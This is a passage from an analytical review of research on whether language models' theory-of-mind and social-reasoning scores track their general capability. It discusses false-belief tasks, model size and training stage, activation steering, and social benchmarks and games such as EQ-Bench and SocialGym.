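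The last candidate is a single mechanism that improves performance on all kinds of problems, such as a better ability to find and use patterns in whatever text the model is given. People usually mean this by a model's general intelligence. The ADeLe results count against its simplest form, in which one quantity determines every ability. Anything that raised that quantity would raise all abilities together, but increasing model size mainly raised knowledge, and reasoning training was associated with higher levels on reasoning and social questions. At least two quantities therefore seem to vary between models. A factor analysis could still find a single strong factor, because developers tend to increase both.

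A single mechanism corresponds to Epoch AI's deep world, and differences in training text or developers' choices correspond to its contingent world. Shared skills fall between the two. Under this explanation, a model could be good at comprehension and logic but bad at theory of mind, because it might lack something else that theory of mind requires. A model that was good at theory of mind but bad at comprehension and logic would be much harder to build, because a model that couldn't follow the story couldn't work out what the people in it believed.

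## Model size, training stage and the false-belief task

The idea that theory of mind emerges as language models get bigger and better dates from early 2023. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, reported that models published before 2020 solved almost none of his 40 false-belief tasks, while the first GPT-3 solved about 40%, GPT-3.5 solved 90% and GPT-4 solved 95%. He suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of improving language skills. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, showed that GPT-3.5 failed when he changed small details of the stories. In one of Kosinski's stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still gave a 95% probability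 that she believed it was full of chocolate. When he added that Sam couldn't read, the probability was 98%. In another story, a man moves a cat from a basket to a box, and the model predicted that he would think the cat was in the basket. Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a high average, because a machine that gets the times tables right but fails on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply.

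Both studies used OpenAI models, and outsiders know little about how the company trained them. If the later models really were better, outsiders could not tell whether the cause was their size, the amount of text they learned from, or their post-training (training after the initial learning from text, such as instruction tuning).

### Forty-one models on the same stories

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tried to separate these causes with 41 open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen 2.5 families. They tested the models on the same 192 passages that Jones and colleagues used.

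In one passage, David and Marta buy wine for a party. David puts it in the garage and goes out for snacks, and while he is away Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends with "David thinks the wine is in the …". Trott and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives the two locations as the next word:

$$\text{log odds} = \log P(\text{start}) - \log P(\text{end})$$

Suppose a model gives "garage" a probability of 0.30 and "fridge" 0.10. The log odds are log 3, or about 1.1. A positive value means the model favours the starting location, which is correct in the false-belief version. In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine, so a negative value is correct.

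Accuracy depends only on whether the log odds are positive or negative. Trott and colleagues also tested for sensitivity, meaning that a model's log odds are reliably lower when the character saw the move. A model can be sensitive without being accurate. For example, if its log odds are about 3 in false-belief passages and about 1 in true-belief ones, they vary with what David knows, but the model still answers "garage" every time and gets half the passages wrong.

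Of the 41 models, 14 were sensitive. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Trott and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from the number of parameters, the amount of training text and whether the model had instruction tuning, which together explained 44% of the variation. Only the number of parameters had a statistically reliable effect. A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a gain of about 8 percentage points, give or take 4.

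The improvement is fairly slow and has exceptions. The best performer, OLMo 2 13B, did better than the 32B model from the same family (B stands for billions of parameters). A supplementary test covered seven other models, five of which had 70 billion parameters or more. All seven were sensitive, but the most accurate scored 73.4%, slightly less than OLMo 2 13B.

The format of the test doesn't seem to explain the modest scores. Instruction-tuned models learn to answer questions, so asking them to complete a sentence could have put them at a disadvantage. But when the researchers turned the last sentence into a question, these models' average score rose only from 59.4% to 62%, and the best ones didn't improve at all.

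The lack of a reliable effect from the amount of training text is only weak evidence that the amount doesn't matter. Models in one family often learn from similar amounts of text, so the amount varies mostly between families, which differ in many other ways. Models from the same family also gave similar answers, so the margin of error on the effect of model size is probably too narrow.

### How a rising false-belief score can mislead

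Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same 192 passages to 17 models from six families and analysed the true-belief and false-belief passages separately. Larger models did better on the false-belief passages but worse on the true-belief ones. This is strange, because true-belief passages ought to be easier. Young children find false beliefs harder, and in a true-belief passage David knows everything the reader knows, so a model could answer correctly just by reporting where the wine is.

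The wine story shows why both versions matter. The right answer is "garage" if David was out when Marta moved the wine and "fridge" if he watched her do it. A small model that answered "fridge" to both versions would score 0% on false belief, and a large model that answered "garage" to both would score 100%. This would look like a large effect of size, but neither model's answers would depend on what David saw, and their scores would be reversed on true belief.

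Real models show a similar but less extreme pattern. Kouwenhoven and colleagues give accuracies for four sizes of OLMo 2 at the end of pre-training, the initial learning from text. The table below converts these into the percentage of passages in which the model chose the starting location. A model that tracks beliefs should choose it often when the character missed the move and rarely when the character saw it, so the difference between the two percentages is the best guide to whether the model uses what the character knows.

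| Final sentence and what the character saw | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "goes to get", missed the move | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| "goes to get", saw the move | 23 | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| **Difference** | **2** | **4** | **44** | **58** |
| "thinks", missed the move | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| "thinks", saw the move | 25 | 31 | 81 | 65 |
| **Difference** | **4** | **25** | **13** | **33** |

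The 7B and 13B models show the problem most clearly. In passages ending with "thinks", the false-belief score rises from 56% for the 7B model to 94% for the 13B model. But the 13B model also chose the starting location in 81% of the passages where the character had watched the move, so the difference between the two kinds of passage fell from 25 points to 13. Each percentage comes from only 48 passages, so the fall may be chance, but the results show no sign of the large improvement in understanding David that the false-belief score alone suggests.

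The table shows that larger OLMo 2 models make more use of what the character knows. In passages ending with "goes to get", the difference rises from 2 points to 58. Averaged over both endings, it rises from 3 points at 1B to 15, 28 and then 46 at 32B. Larger models are also more likely to name the starting location regardless of what the character knows, which inflates their false-belief scores and lowers their true-belief scores.

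The table also casts doubt on Trott and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 13B beats OLMo 2 32B. On the same passages, the 32B model averages 73% across all four conditions and the 13B model 64%. The two teams calculated word probabilities slightly differently, and the table's figures come from the end of pre-training, while Trott and colleagues tested the released models. If details like these can reverse the order of two models, a single exception to the size trend is weak evidence against that trend.

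Kosinski found the same problem when he revised his study as *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Each task now includes a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and versions of all four with the locations or contents swapped. A model gets credit only if it answers all 16 prompts correctly. The score of the best GPT-3.5-era model in the original study fell from 90% to 60% after he changed the stories at reviewers' request, and then to 20% with the true-belief controls. GPT-4 fell only from 95% to 75%. Most of the older model's success therefore depended on the absence of controls, unlike GPT-4's.

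### The effect of the word "thinks"

The wording of the final sentence has a large effect on the answers. When the character has seen the move, OLMo 2 13B chooses the starting location in 10% of passages that end with "goes to get" and in 81% of otherwise identical passages that end with "thinks". Across their sample, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that "thinks" improved false-belief scores and lowered true-belief scores.

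They explain this by how people use the word "thinks". Someone who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Alex may be wrong. A model that learns from a lot of such text could associate "thinks" with mistaken beliefs, and would then tend to choose the place where the wine isn't.

Trott and colleagues found that human participants, too, were more likely to name the starting location after "thinks", and the size of this effect was almost exactly in the middle of the models' results. People responded much more strongly than the models to what the character had seen. Trott and colleagues also found that "thinks" had a bigger effect on larger models. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found about the same effect at every size, but they tested fewer than half as many models.

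To test whether the wording causes the answers, Kouwenhoven and colleagues intervened on the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They recorded the activations at the last word of paired passages that differed only in the final sentence. They subtracted the activations for "goes to get" from those for "thinks" and called the result a think vector. They then added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed a new passage. To keep a story's details out of the vector used to test it, they built the vector for each of the 12 stories from the other 11.

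Adding the vector to passages with "goes to get" had much the same effect as changing the wording to "thinks": the model did better on false belief and worse on true belief. Subtracting it from passages with "thinks" improved true-belief accuracy. The effects were clearest in layers 10 to 12, around the middle of the model. Contrary to the overall pattern, adding the vector to false-belief passages that already contained "thinks" made the model less accurate, perhaps because accuracy was already near its maximum and the addition only disturbed it.

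The experiment is good evidence that the wording has a causal effect on the answers. It is weaker evidence that the verb itself has this effect, because "thinks the wine is in the" and "goes to get the wine from the" differ in more than one word, and only the second describes an action. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with other verbs, such as "believe" and "assume".

Instruction tuning weakened the crossover, mainly by improving false-belief answers after "goes to get", while training for step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. But the researchers read each answer from the probability of the next word, so the reasoning models couldn't write out any reasoning first, and this result is weak evidence of how they perform when they can.

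### When the ability appears during training

The developers of OLMo 2 publish checkpoints, copies of the model saved at many points during training, so researchers can see when each ability appears. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that the 7B model passed 80% on BLiMP, a grammar test, within its first 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but needed at least 300 billion to settle above chance on the false-belief task. Its grammar score then stayed steady, while its false-belief scores kept fluctuating.

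Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family whose models were each trained on 299 billion tokens. The Pythia models stayed at chance even at 12 billion parameters. OLMo 2 1B also stayed at chance, despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. Only OLMo 2 7B and 13B, trained on about 4 and 5 trillion tokens, rose above chance, and they did so late in pre-training. A model seems to need both enough parameters and enough text. The content of the training data also differs between the two families, so quantity may not fully explain Pythia's failure. But Pythia's training ended at about the point where OLMo 2 7B was only beginning to do reliably better than chance.

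Near the end of the main part of pre-training, OLMo 2 13B abruptly got better at false-belief passages with "goes to get" and worse at true-belief passages with "thinks". In both cases it chose the starting location more often, so part of the apparent new ability may be a shift toward that answer. Post-training on example answers and on preferences between answers improved the 13B model's false-belief score after "goes to get" but left its scores after "thinks" almost unchanged. Rivière and colleagues consider false-belief passages with "goes to get" the most informative condition, because the word "thinks" isn't there to hint at the answer and reporting the object's current location gives the wrong one.

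They also changed the questions to test the model's comprehension of the stories. OLMo 2 13B could usually identify where the object was at the beginning and end and who had moved it, and it learned to do this before it did well on beliefs, as one would expect if theory-of-mind tests and other tests share skills such as keeping track of events. But when a passage ended with a sentence about what Marta thinks, the model favoured the garage, even though Marta had moved the wine from there to the fridge herself. Ullman found much the same mistake in GPT-3.5. The model favoured the garage more strongly if David had missed the move, although his absence doesn't affect what Marta knows. When asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, it tended to name Marta instead of David.

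The size at which models start to succeed depends heavily on the test. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used very short stories in which two people paint a cup different colours and an observer sees only one of them do it. The model must say what colour the observer thinks the cup is. The three 3B models they tested failed or were unreliable. One scored 87%, but its accuracy varied by 28 points depending on which colour came last. Three 7B models solved the task in either order, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors. But OLMo 2 7B gets only about 57% right on the longer wine-style stories, so the finding that false-belief understanding appears at 7 billion parameters applies only to one kind of story.

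### Newer versions of similar size

Aoshima and Akiyama (2025), in *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, compared successive versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral models, mostly with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their comprehension test had 20 questions about the facts of a story, such as which room a stethoscope was in at the beginning. They used two sets of 80 questions to test false beliefs. In one question from the first set, Emily puts a jar of peanut butter in her shopping cart without knowing it is contaminated, and the model must choose what she will do next. The other set is about people who have been deceived, such as a customer buying herbal tea from a company that hides a toxic ingredient. Each question has two options, and a model's score is the probability it assigns to the correct one.

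Comprehension improved from version to version in all three series. Scores on both kinds of false-belief question also rose in Mistral, but both fell in Llama, and the deception scores fell in Phi. Post-training also raised comprehension, by 0.05 to 0.29, and lowered deception scores, by 0.05 to 0.16, in all five pairs of models that Aoshima and Akiyama compared. They conclude that better language comprehension doesn't necessarily bring better theory of mind.

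The questions allow another explanation for this apparent dissociation. Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged only about 0.2 on both sets of false-belief questions, where guessing would give 0.5, so it must consistently prefer the wrong option. In the peanut butter question, the wrong option is for Emily to tell the store manager about the contamination and refuse to buy the jar. In the herbal tea question, it is for the customer to return the tea and report the company. Post-training teaches models to favour responsible behaviour, which could lead them to choose such options more often even if it left them just as able to work out what Emily knows. Testing models on a version in which the responsible option was also correct would help to show which explanation is right.

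### What size can stand for

None of the studies of size and the false-belief task calculated a general capability score for its models. Size is a reasonable substitute within one family, such as the Qwen1.5 models in Ren and colleagues' table, but much less so across families and generations. Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B are nearly the same size, but OLMo 2 was trained on about 17 times as much text. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is only slightly larger than the Llama 2 7B chat model but much better at comprehension. Developers haven't published the sizes of many of the most capable models, including GPT-4.

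Some arithmetic shows how little the size results reveal about tracking. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between number of parameters and the general factor. In Trott and colleagues' sample, the correlation between size and false-belief accuracy can't have been higher than about 0.66, because size and two other properties together explained 44% of the variation. Suppose that both figures held in a single set of models. Rearranging the formula for the partial correlation, the correlation between false-belief accuracy and general capability would be

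$$r = 0.66 \times 0.54 + 0.63\,p \approx 0.36 + 0.63\,p$$

where *p* is the partial correlation between the two after controlling for size. If size were the only thing connecting them, *p* would be 0 and the correlation would be 0.36. But *p* can be anything from −1 to 1, so the correlation could be anywhere between −0.27 and 0.99. Knowing that bigger models do better on both kinds of test leaves open almost every possibility, from near-perfect tracking to a mild trade-off.

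Testing the same models on false belief and on other abilities is more informative. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 open-weight models on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, including one on false belief and one on recursive mindreading (what one character thinks another thinks). The models averaged 77% on the false-belief questions, compared with 98% for people. Scores across the 13 tasks shared two main dimensions, and the first was closely tied to scale.

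Hou and colleagues then sorted the tasks into five groups by what they are supposed to measure, and put the two theory-of-mind tasks together as "social reasoning". If these groups corresponded to real abilities in models, a model's score on one task should help to predict its score on another in the same group, beyond what the first shared dimension already predicts. Taken together, the five groups had no reliable advantage over random groups of the same sizes. This counts somewhat against a separate theory-of-mind ability, though with only two social tasks the test could easily have missed one. Larger models had higher scores, but they were not consistently closer to humans in the kinds of errors they made or in how well their stated confidence matched their accuracy.

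## Correlations of social tests and social games with general benchmarks

Scoring the same models on a social test and a general benchmark avoids using model size as a stand-in for capability. The strongest published evidence that social scores track general capability comes from *EQ-Bench* (Paech, 2023), which reported a correlation of 0.97 between scores on a test of emotional understanding and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

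### EQ-Bench and the correlation of 0.97

EQ-Bench has 60 questions, each about a short, tense dialogue written by GPT-4. In one, Cecilia tells a critic named Brandon that his reviews can ruin lives and that he has no feeling for art. Brandon answers that artists who can't take criticism should find other work. The model being tested then rates from 0 to 10 how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel.

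The scoring method rescales the four ratings to add up to 10, measures how far each is from the matching reference rating, and subtracts the total distance from 10. If a model answers 6, 0, 7 and 7, the rescaled ratings are 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5. The reference ratings are 1, 0, 4 and 5, so the total distance is 4 and the model scores 6. Random answers score about 0 on average. The test's creators chose the reference ratings themselves.

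Paech expected emotional understanding in language models to correlate strongly with general ability, because nearly all the models share a similar design and learn from huge collections of text on every subject. Studies disagree about whether emotional intelligence and IQ are related in people. He concluded that emotional understanding could serve as a proxy for a model's broad intelligence.

The correlation of 0.97 is based on 16 models. Its approximate 95% interval is 0.91 to 0.99, but this assumes that the models are independent, which they aren't. Three are Llama 2 chat models, a fourth is a fine-tuned version of the largest of those, and two are versions of GPT-3.5. The models also differ widely in capability. The weakest scored 27% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and GPT-4 scored 86%.

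Among the eight models that scored between 59% and 71% on MMLU, the correlation between MMLU and EQ-Bench scores is only about 0.69. Llama 2 70B and OpenChat 3.5, for example, scored 63% and 64% on MMLU but 52 and 37 on EQ-Bench. The narrower range alone should lower the correlation from 0.97 to about 0.76, so the relation seems to be much the same in the middle of the range as over the whole of it. But the high overall correlation does not mean that MMLU scores can be used to tell which of two similar models is better at reading emotions.

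The result is also somewhat circular, because Paech listed agreement with general benchmarks among the features a good test should have, then counted the high correlation as evidence that EQ-Bench worked. SECEU is an earlier test of emotional understanding with almost the same question format, but its correlation with EQ-Bench is below 0.3 across the nine models that have scores on both. On these figures, EQ-Bench lacks discriminant validity, because it correlates far more with an exam than with the other test of emotions. The problem may lie in SECEU, which scored Curie, a weak early OpenAI model, above the average person and whose reference answers came from the average response of a crowd.

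Paech warned that EQ-Bench scores would bunch together as models approached the limits of what its creators could write and judge. He has since changed the format. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists EQ-Bench 3, released in 2025, as a role-play test with 45 samples. The correlation of 0.97 was measured on the original questionnaire with models from 2023, and there is no reason to assume that it holds for a role-play test.

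### Ten models playing 22 games

A questionnaire about emotions and an exam are both reading tests with fixed answers, which could explain much of the agreement between their scores. Games are a better check because a player has to use what it works out about others. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) had ten models play 22 games against one another, and each game's rules decided the winner. Three models were from OpenAI (GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini), three from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen series. The Gemma and Qwen models have between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters.

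The games fall into five groups. In the six hidden-role games, such as Werewolves and Spyfall, players talk to find out who is secretly on the other side. The bluffing games include Liar's Dice and Coup. The economic games involve bargaining and trading, and the normal-form games are short strategic contests like the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. The two social-strategy games involve forming alliances and voting players out.

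He and colleagues turned the results of the 18 competitive games into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The difference between two ratings gives the expected share of wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

GPT-5-mini had the highest overall rating, at 1122, and Qwen3-1.7B the lowest, at 922. This 200-point gap means GPT-5-mini should beat Qwen3-1.7B about 76% of the time.

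They then compared the ratings with six outside benchmarks. MMLU-Pro and GPQA test general knowledge and reasoning, and ToMBench and FANToM test theory of mind. ConfAIde and PrivacyLens test whether a model recognises when it would be wrong to share private information. The table gives the rank correlations across the ten models.

| Rating | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | ToMBench | FANToM | ConfAIde | PrivacyLens |
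|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All competitive games | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
| Hidden-role games | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| Normal-form games | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Economic games | −0.05 | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.12 | 0.61 |

Models that do well on general benchmarks also tend to win hidden-role games. The correlations with theory-of-mind tests are slightly higher, but with only ten models, the difference between 0.81 and 0.90 could easily be due to chance. The top two rows are also nearly the same result, because hidden-role games make up 43% of the competitive games played and produce almost the same ranking of models as the full set.

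Hidden-role games require many skills besides theory of mind. In Werewolves, the Villagers have to remember who said what, argue their case and agree on whom to vote out. Villagers played by GPT-5-mini cast 77% of their votes for a werewolf and those played by Qwen3-1.7B cast 16%, compared with 39% expected from random voting.

When He and colleagues replayed the same games without the discussion, GPT-5-mini's Villagers won 30% of the time instead of 96%, and the gap between the best and worst Werewolves ratings shrank from 725 points to 232. When a turn of private reasoning replaced the discussion, GPT-5-mini's Villagers won only 22%. Most of the difference between models in this game depends on what the players tell one another, including what one of them has learned by secretly inspecting another player. Communicating well in the discussion is a social skill, but it requires good comprehension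 and clear writing, which also raise scores on general benchmarks.

### Games that don't track general capability

The correlation of −0.05 in the economic row is weak evidence that a model's rating in these games is unrelated to its general ability. With only ten models, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.66 to 0.60. The row also covers just two games, Bargaining and a card-trading game called Bohnanza. GPT-5-mini was clearly the best at them, and the other nine models were within 64 points of one another, too close to separate any pair reliably.

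The rules of a game also matter. In Bargaining, two players propose ways to split ten tokens, neither gets anything if they don't agree, and whoever has more tokens after ten rounds wins. A player who accepts three tokens gains three, but the opponent gains seven. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half and won 56% of its games. GPT-4o rejected 78% of such offers and won 76% of its games. GPT-5-mini may have understood its opponents well but put more weight on its own tokens than on the difference between the players' totals.

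In some other games, a weak model wins because its habits happen to suit the rules. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in Sheriff of Nottingham, in which merchants try to smuggle goods past an inspector and may offer bribes. As a merchant it almost never smuggled, and as the inspector it opened 84% of the bags that came with a bribe. GPT-5-mini opened only 20% and accepted the bribes for the rest, although smugglers who got through gained more than they paid in bribes.

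Qwen3-1.7B also came first in Insider, where players ask yes-or-no questions to find a word that one of them secretly knows. Its players asked such poor questions that the one who knew the word usually had to say it, which revealed who that player was. GPT-5-mini's players found the word together, so the one who knew it did not stand out.

The table leaves out the bluffing games, such as Sheriff. Their published ratings have a rank correlation of about 0.24 with MMLU-Pro. In the normal-form games, the typical model scored only 10 points better than a random player, partly because no strategy can beat random play by much at rock-paper-scissors. Games like rock-paper-scissors can't show whether social skill tracks general capability, because skill has little effect on who wins.

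He and colleagues suspect that current training methods improve strategic play less than they improve reasoning and theory of mind, the skills that hidden-role games reward. The results are consistent with this, but they don't show that models with low ratings in these games are worse at working out what other players think.

### How the two theory-of-mind tests compare

He et al. publish each model's score on every benchmark, so readers can calculate how the theory-of-mind tests correlate with the general ones across the same ten models. ToMBench has a rank correlation of 0.83 with MMLU-Pro and 0.79 with GPQA. FANToM's correlations are much lower, at 0.58 and 0.49.

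ToMBench correlates with general capability at least as strongly as ordinary benchmarks correlate with each other (the median in Epoch AI's collection is 0.73). It also correlates more with MMLU-Pro than with FANToM (0.73), although ToMBench and FANToM are both supposed to measure theory of mind. With ten models, none of these differences is reliable. For example, the interval around FANToM's 0.58 runs from about −0.08 to 0.88.

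Much of FANToM's lower correlation comes from a few models whose ranks differ greatly between the two tests:

| Model | MMLU-Pro (%) | Rank | FANToM (%) | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 72.7 | 3 | 21.2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.2 | 4 | 27.3 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.5 | 7 | 40.2 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.7 | 9 | 32.7 | 5 |

Gemma 3 4B is far behind Qwen3-32B in general knowledge but ahead of it on FANToM, which tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation. The four Qwen models have the four lowest FANToM scores. This suggests that developers' choices can, to some extent, affect one ability more than the other. But with only one test of each kind, it could also be that Qwen models handle FANToM's format badly.

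### Keeping a secret

In the game of Chameleon, everyone except one player, the Chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, then they discuss the clues and vote on who the Chameleon is. If they catch the Chameleon, it can still win by guessing the word. To give a good clue, you have to convince the others that you know the word without giving it away to the Chameleon, so you have to consider what both can work out.

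Small models are very bad at giving clues without revealing the secret word. In one game with the category "weather events", all four of Qwen3-1.7B's players gave the secret word, "sleet", as their clue. The model did the same in every other game it played. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue.

He and colleagues counted how often each model kept the secret word out of its clues, and how often it avoided naming the secret location in Spyfall, a similar game. These measures correlated with FANToM at 0.85 and 0.91, and with PrivacyLens at 0.76 and 0.65. Their correlations with MMLU-Pro and GPQA were only 0.34 to 0.51. In the first table, winning instead correlated strongly with general benchmarks and weakly with privacy benchmarks.

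A partial correlation can show how much of the link between secret keeping and FANToM is left after controlling for general ability. He and colleagues don't report one, so the following is an original calculation from their published figures, and with ten models it can only be a rough estimate. It takes the correlation of 0.85 between the Chameleon measure and FANToM, FANToM's 0.58 with MMLU-Pro, and 0.51 as the Chameleon measure's correlation with MMLU-Pro:

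$$\frac{0.85 - 0.51 \times 0.58}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.51^2)(1 - 0.58^2)}} \approx 0.79$$

Using 0.34 instead of 0.51 gives 0.85. General ability, as measured by MMLU-Pro, therefore explains hardly any of the link. The 95% interval around 0.79 is very wide, from about 0.26 to 0.95, but excludes zero.

This is some of the best evidence for a social ability that doesn't simply follow general capability, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. One is that the models come from only three developers. The Qwen models score lowest on FANToM and are also the worst at keeping secrets. When a language model rated secret keeping across all 22 games, on a scale from −10 to 0, the six OpenAI and Gemma models all scored −0.8 or −0.9, and the four Qwen models scored between −1.3 and −2.0. If something in Qwen's training hurt both FANToM scores and secret keeping, the two would correlate strongly across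 these ten models even if neither ability depended on the other. Controlling for MMLU-Pro doesn't remove a difference between developers.

The other problem is that the Chameleon measure covers only the clues and not the discussion afterwards, in which GPT-5-mini named the secret word in 70% of its games and GPT-4o in 96%. In one game, GPT-5-mini's players hinted at rugby with "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that all four clues pointed to rugby. When nobody had given the word as a clue, a caught Chameleon guessed it 63% of the time if someone named it in the discussion and 15% of the time if nobody did. GPT-4o has the highest FANToM score of the ten models, so a measure based on the discussion would make the link with FANToM look much weaker.

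The game's instructions may be partly to blame, since they don't warn players that the Chameleon can read the discussion. But the rules list the Chameleon among the participants, and its messages appear in the discussion, so a player who was keeping track of what it knew would have noticed that it could read the other messages.

Secret keeping in Chameleon had a correlation of −0.32 with scores on ConfAIde, a privacy benchmark, apparently because ConfAIde's scoring counts any mention of the person whose secret is at stake as a leak. Two of the Gemma models often named that person when explaining why they were protecting them. When He and colleagues scored only the reply, the correlation rose to 0.37.

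### Which kinds of mental state improve with better models

A single theory-of-mind score can also hide differences between tasks. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 8,513 multiple-choice questions covering 46 types of task, adapted mostly from psychology. The models ranged from Llama 2 (2023) to GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max (late 2025). Average accuracy rose from around 50% for the Llama 2 models to over 80% for the best model, and larger models beat smaller ones from the same family and period.

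The overall trend is what tracking predicts, but the tasks behave very differently:

| What the questions ask about | How the models did |
|---|---|
| Emotions, desires and non-literal speech such as sarcasm | Mostly 80% to 95% |
| Beliefs and knowledge | A wide spread, with the best models far ahead of the middling ones |
| What another person can see | Low for every model, with a median of about 20% |

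More capable models clearly score higher on questions about beliefs and knowledge. Questions about emotions don't separate the models as well, because most models already answer nearly all of them correctly. A test that easy will correlate weakly with general capability even if the underlying abilities are closely linked.

A category can contain both easy and hard tasks. Nearly all the models did well on questions about a person who wants several things at once, with an average of about 95%. The average was only about 60% on the yummy-yucky task, which toddlers can do and which is about people liking different foods. Llama 2 7B scored below 20% on it. GPT-5.1 got 96% on questions about hidden emotions, which children understand fairly late, but 62% on an easier task about whether someone who hasn't seen a thing knows about it.

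Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that models learn about minds from patterns in text rather than from perceiving the world, as children do. That could be right, but the results on questions about what people can see are weak support for it. The questions have four options, so a score of 20% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that something leads the models to a particular wrong answer. The category has only two tasks, and the researchers made the 300 questions in one of them by swapping different objects into five groups of example questions. If a model gets one of the originals wrong, it will probably get all the copies wrong too. The instructions also told the models to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, which makes it much harder to picture a scene from somebody else's position.

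Tong and colleagues compare the models by release date and size, not by general benchmark scores, so their results can't be used to calculate a correlation like the ones from SocialGym. The results do show that such a correlation would depend heavily on the mix of tasks. A test made up mainly of false-belief questions would probably track general capability much better than one about emotions, as much because of the questions' difficulty as because of the abilities they test.

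### When the models are close in capability

*Social Arena*, by Wang and colleagues, makes the strongest claim against a link with general capability, concluding that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal to problem-solving abilities". Wang and colleagues had people compare 15 models in role-play, with at least three people judging each pair of answers. In one scenario, two former colleagues meet for coffee, one with a successful start-up and the other facing a reorganisation at work. The model has to think through the situation and write what the one with the start-up says next.

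The paper calls social and general ability orthogonal, which would mean a correlation of about zero, but it reports no correlation. Its evidence is two pairs of models with similar results on science, coding and agent benchmarks but clearly different social ratings. GLM-5, for example, was rated well below Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such exceptions are common even when two abilities are closely linked. If social and general ability correlated at 0.8, about 21 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 models would still be in the opposite order on the two. Social ability also seems to track general ability at the bottom of the leaderboard, where smaller models such as Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b came last.

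The study's evidence on how to measure social ability is more convincing. In a sample of 152 comparisons, a single human annotator agreed with the experts' verdict 84% of the time, while language-model judges agreed only 43% to 45%. A correlation between general capability and a social score awarded by another model may therefore depend on the judging model's preferences. In SocialGym, by contrast, a model judge's average scores ranked the players almost exactly as the Elo ratings did, but the judge could see who had won.

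*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared only five frontier models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.7. In each of the test's 137 questions, set in everyday Chinese situations, the model ranks three possible responses from best to worst. Only the exact order counts as correct, so guessing would score about 0.17. The models scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and 14 people averaged 0.70. The intervals around the five models' scores all overlap, so the order of the models is uncertain.

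The models' ranking varied a lot by social skill. Gemini and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores but the lowest communication scores, at 0.39 and 0.36. Claude, which ranked last overall, had the highest communication score, at 0.50. Across the five models, the rank correlation between the communication score and the overall score is about −0.87, even though the overall score includes the communication questions.

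Qi and colleagues infer that communication may be a fairly independent skill that doesn't reliably improve with model size or current training. The evidence is thin. The test has only 12 communication questions, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.50 is less than two questions. Qi and colleagues ran the test three times, but the models mostly gave the same answers each time, so the repeats add little information. They also looked closely at communication because it had the lowest scores, and it isn't surprising that one of 11 skills reverses the order of five similar models. They don't report the five models' scores on general benchmarks, so their results don't directly show whether theory-of-mind scores track general capability.

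Within communication, Claude got every question about multi-turn conversations right and every question about nonverbal communication wrong. Qwen3.6-Plus did the reverse, although the two models' overall scores were almost the same. If this pattern held with more questions, it would show a dissociation between two social skills in models of similar strength. But it is based on very few questions. One is about how to greet someone at a first meeting, and most people rank bowing at 180 degrees last, while Claude and GPT-5.5 always rank it second.

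## Whether theory-of-mind tests measure mental-state reasoning or general test skill

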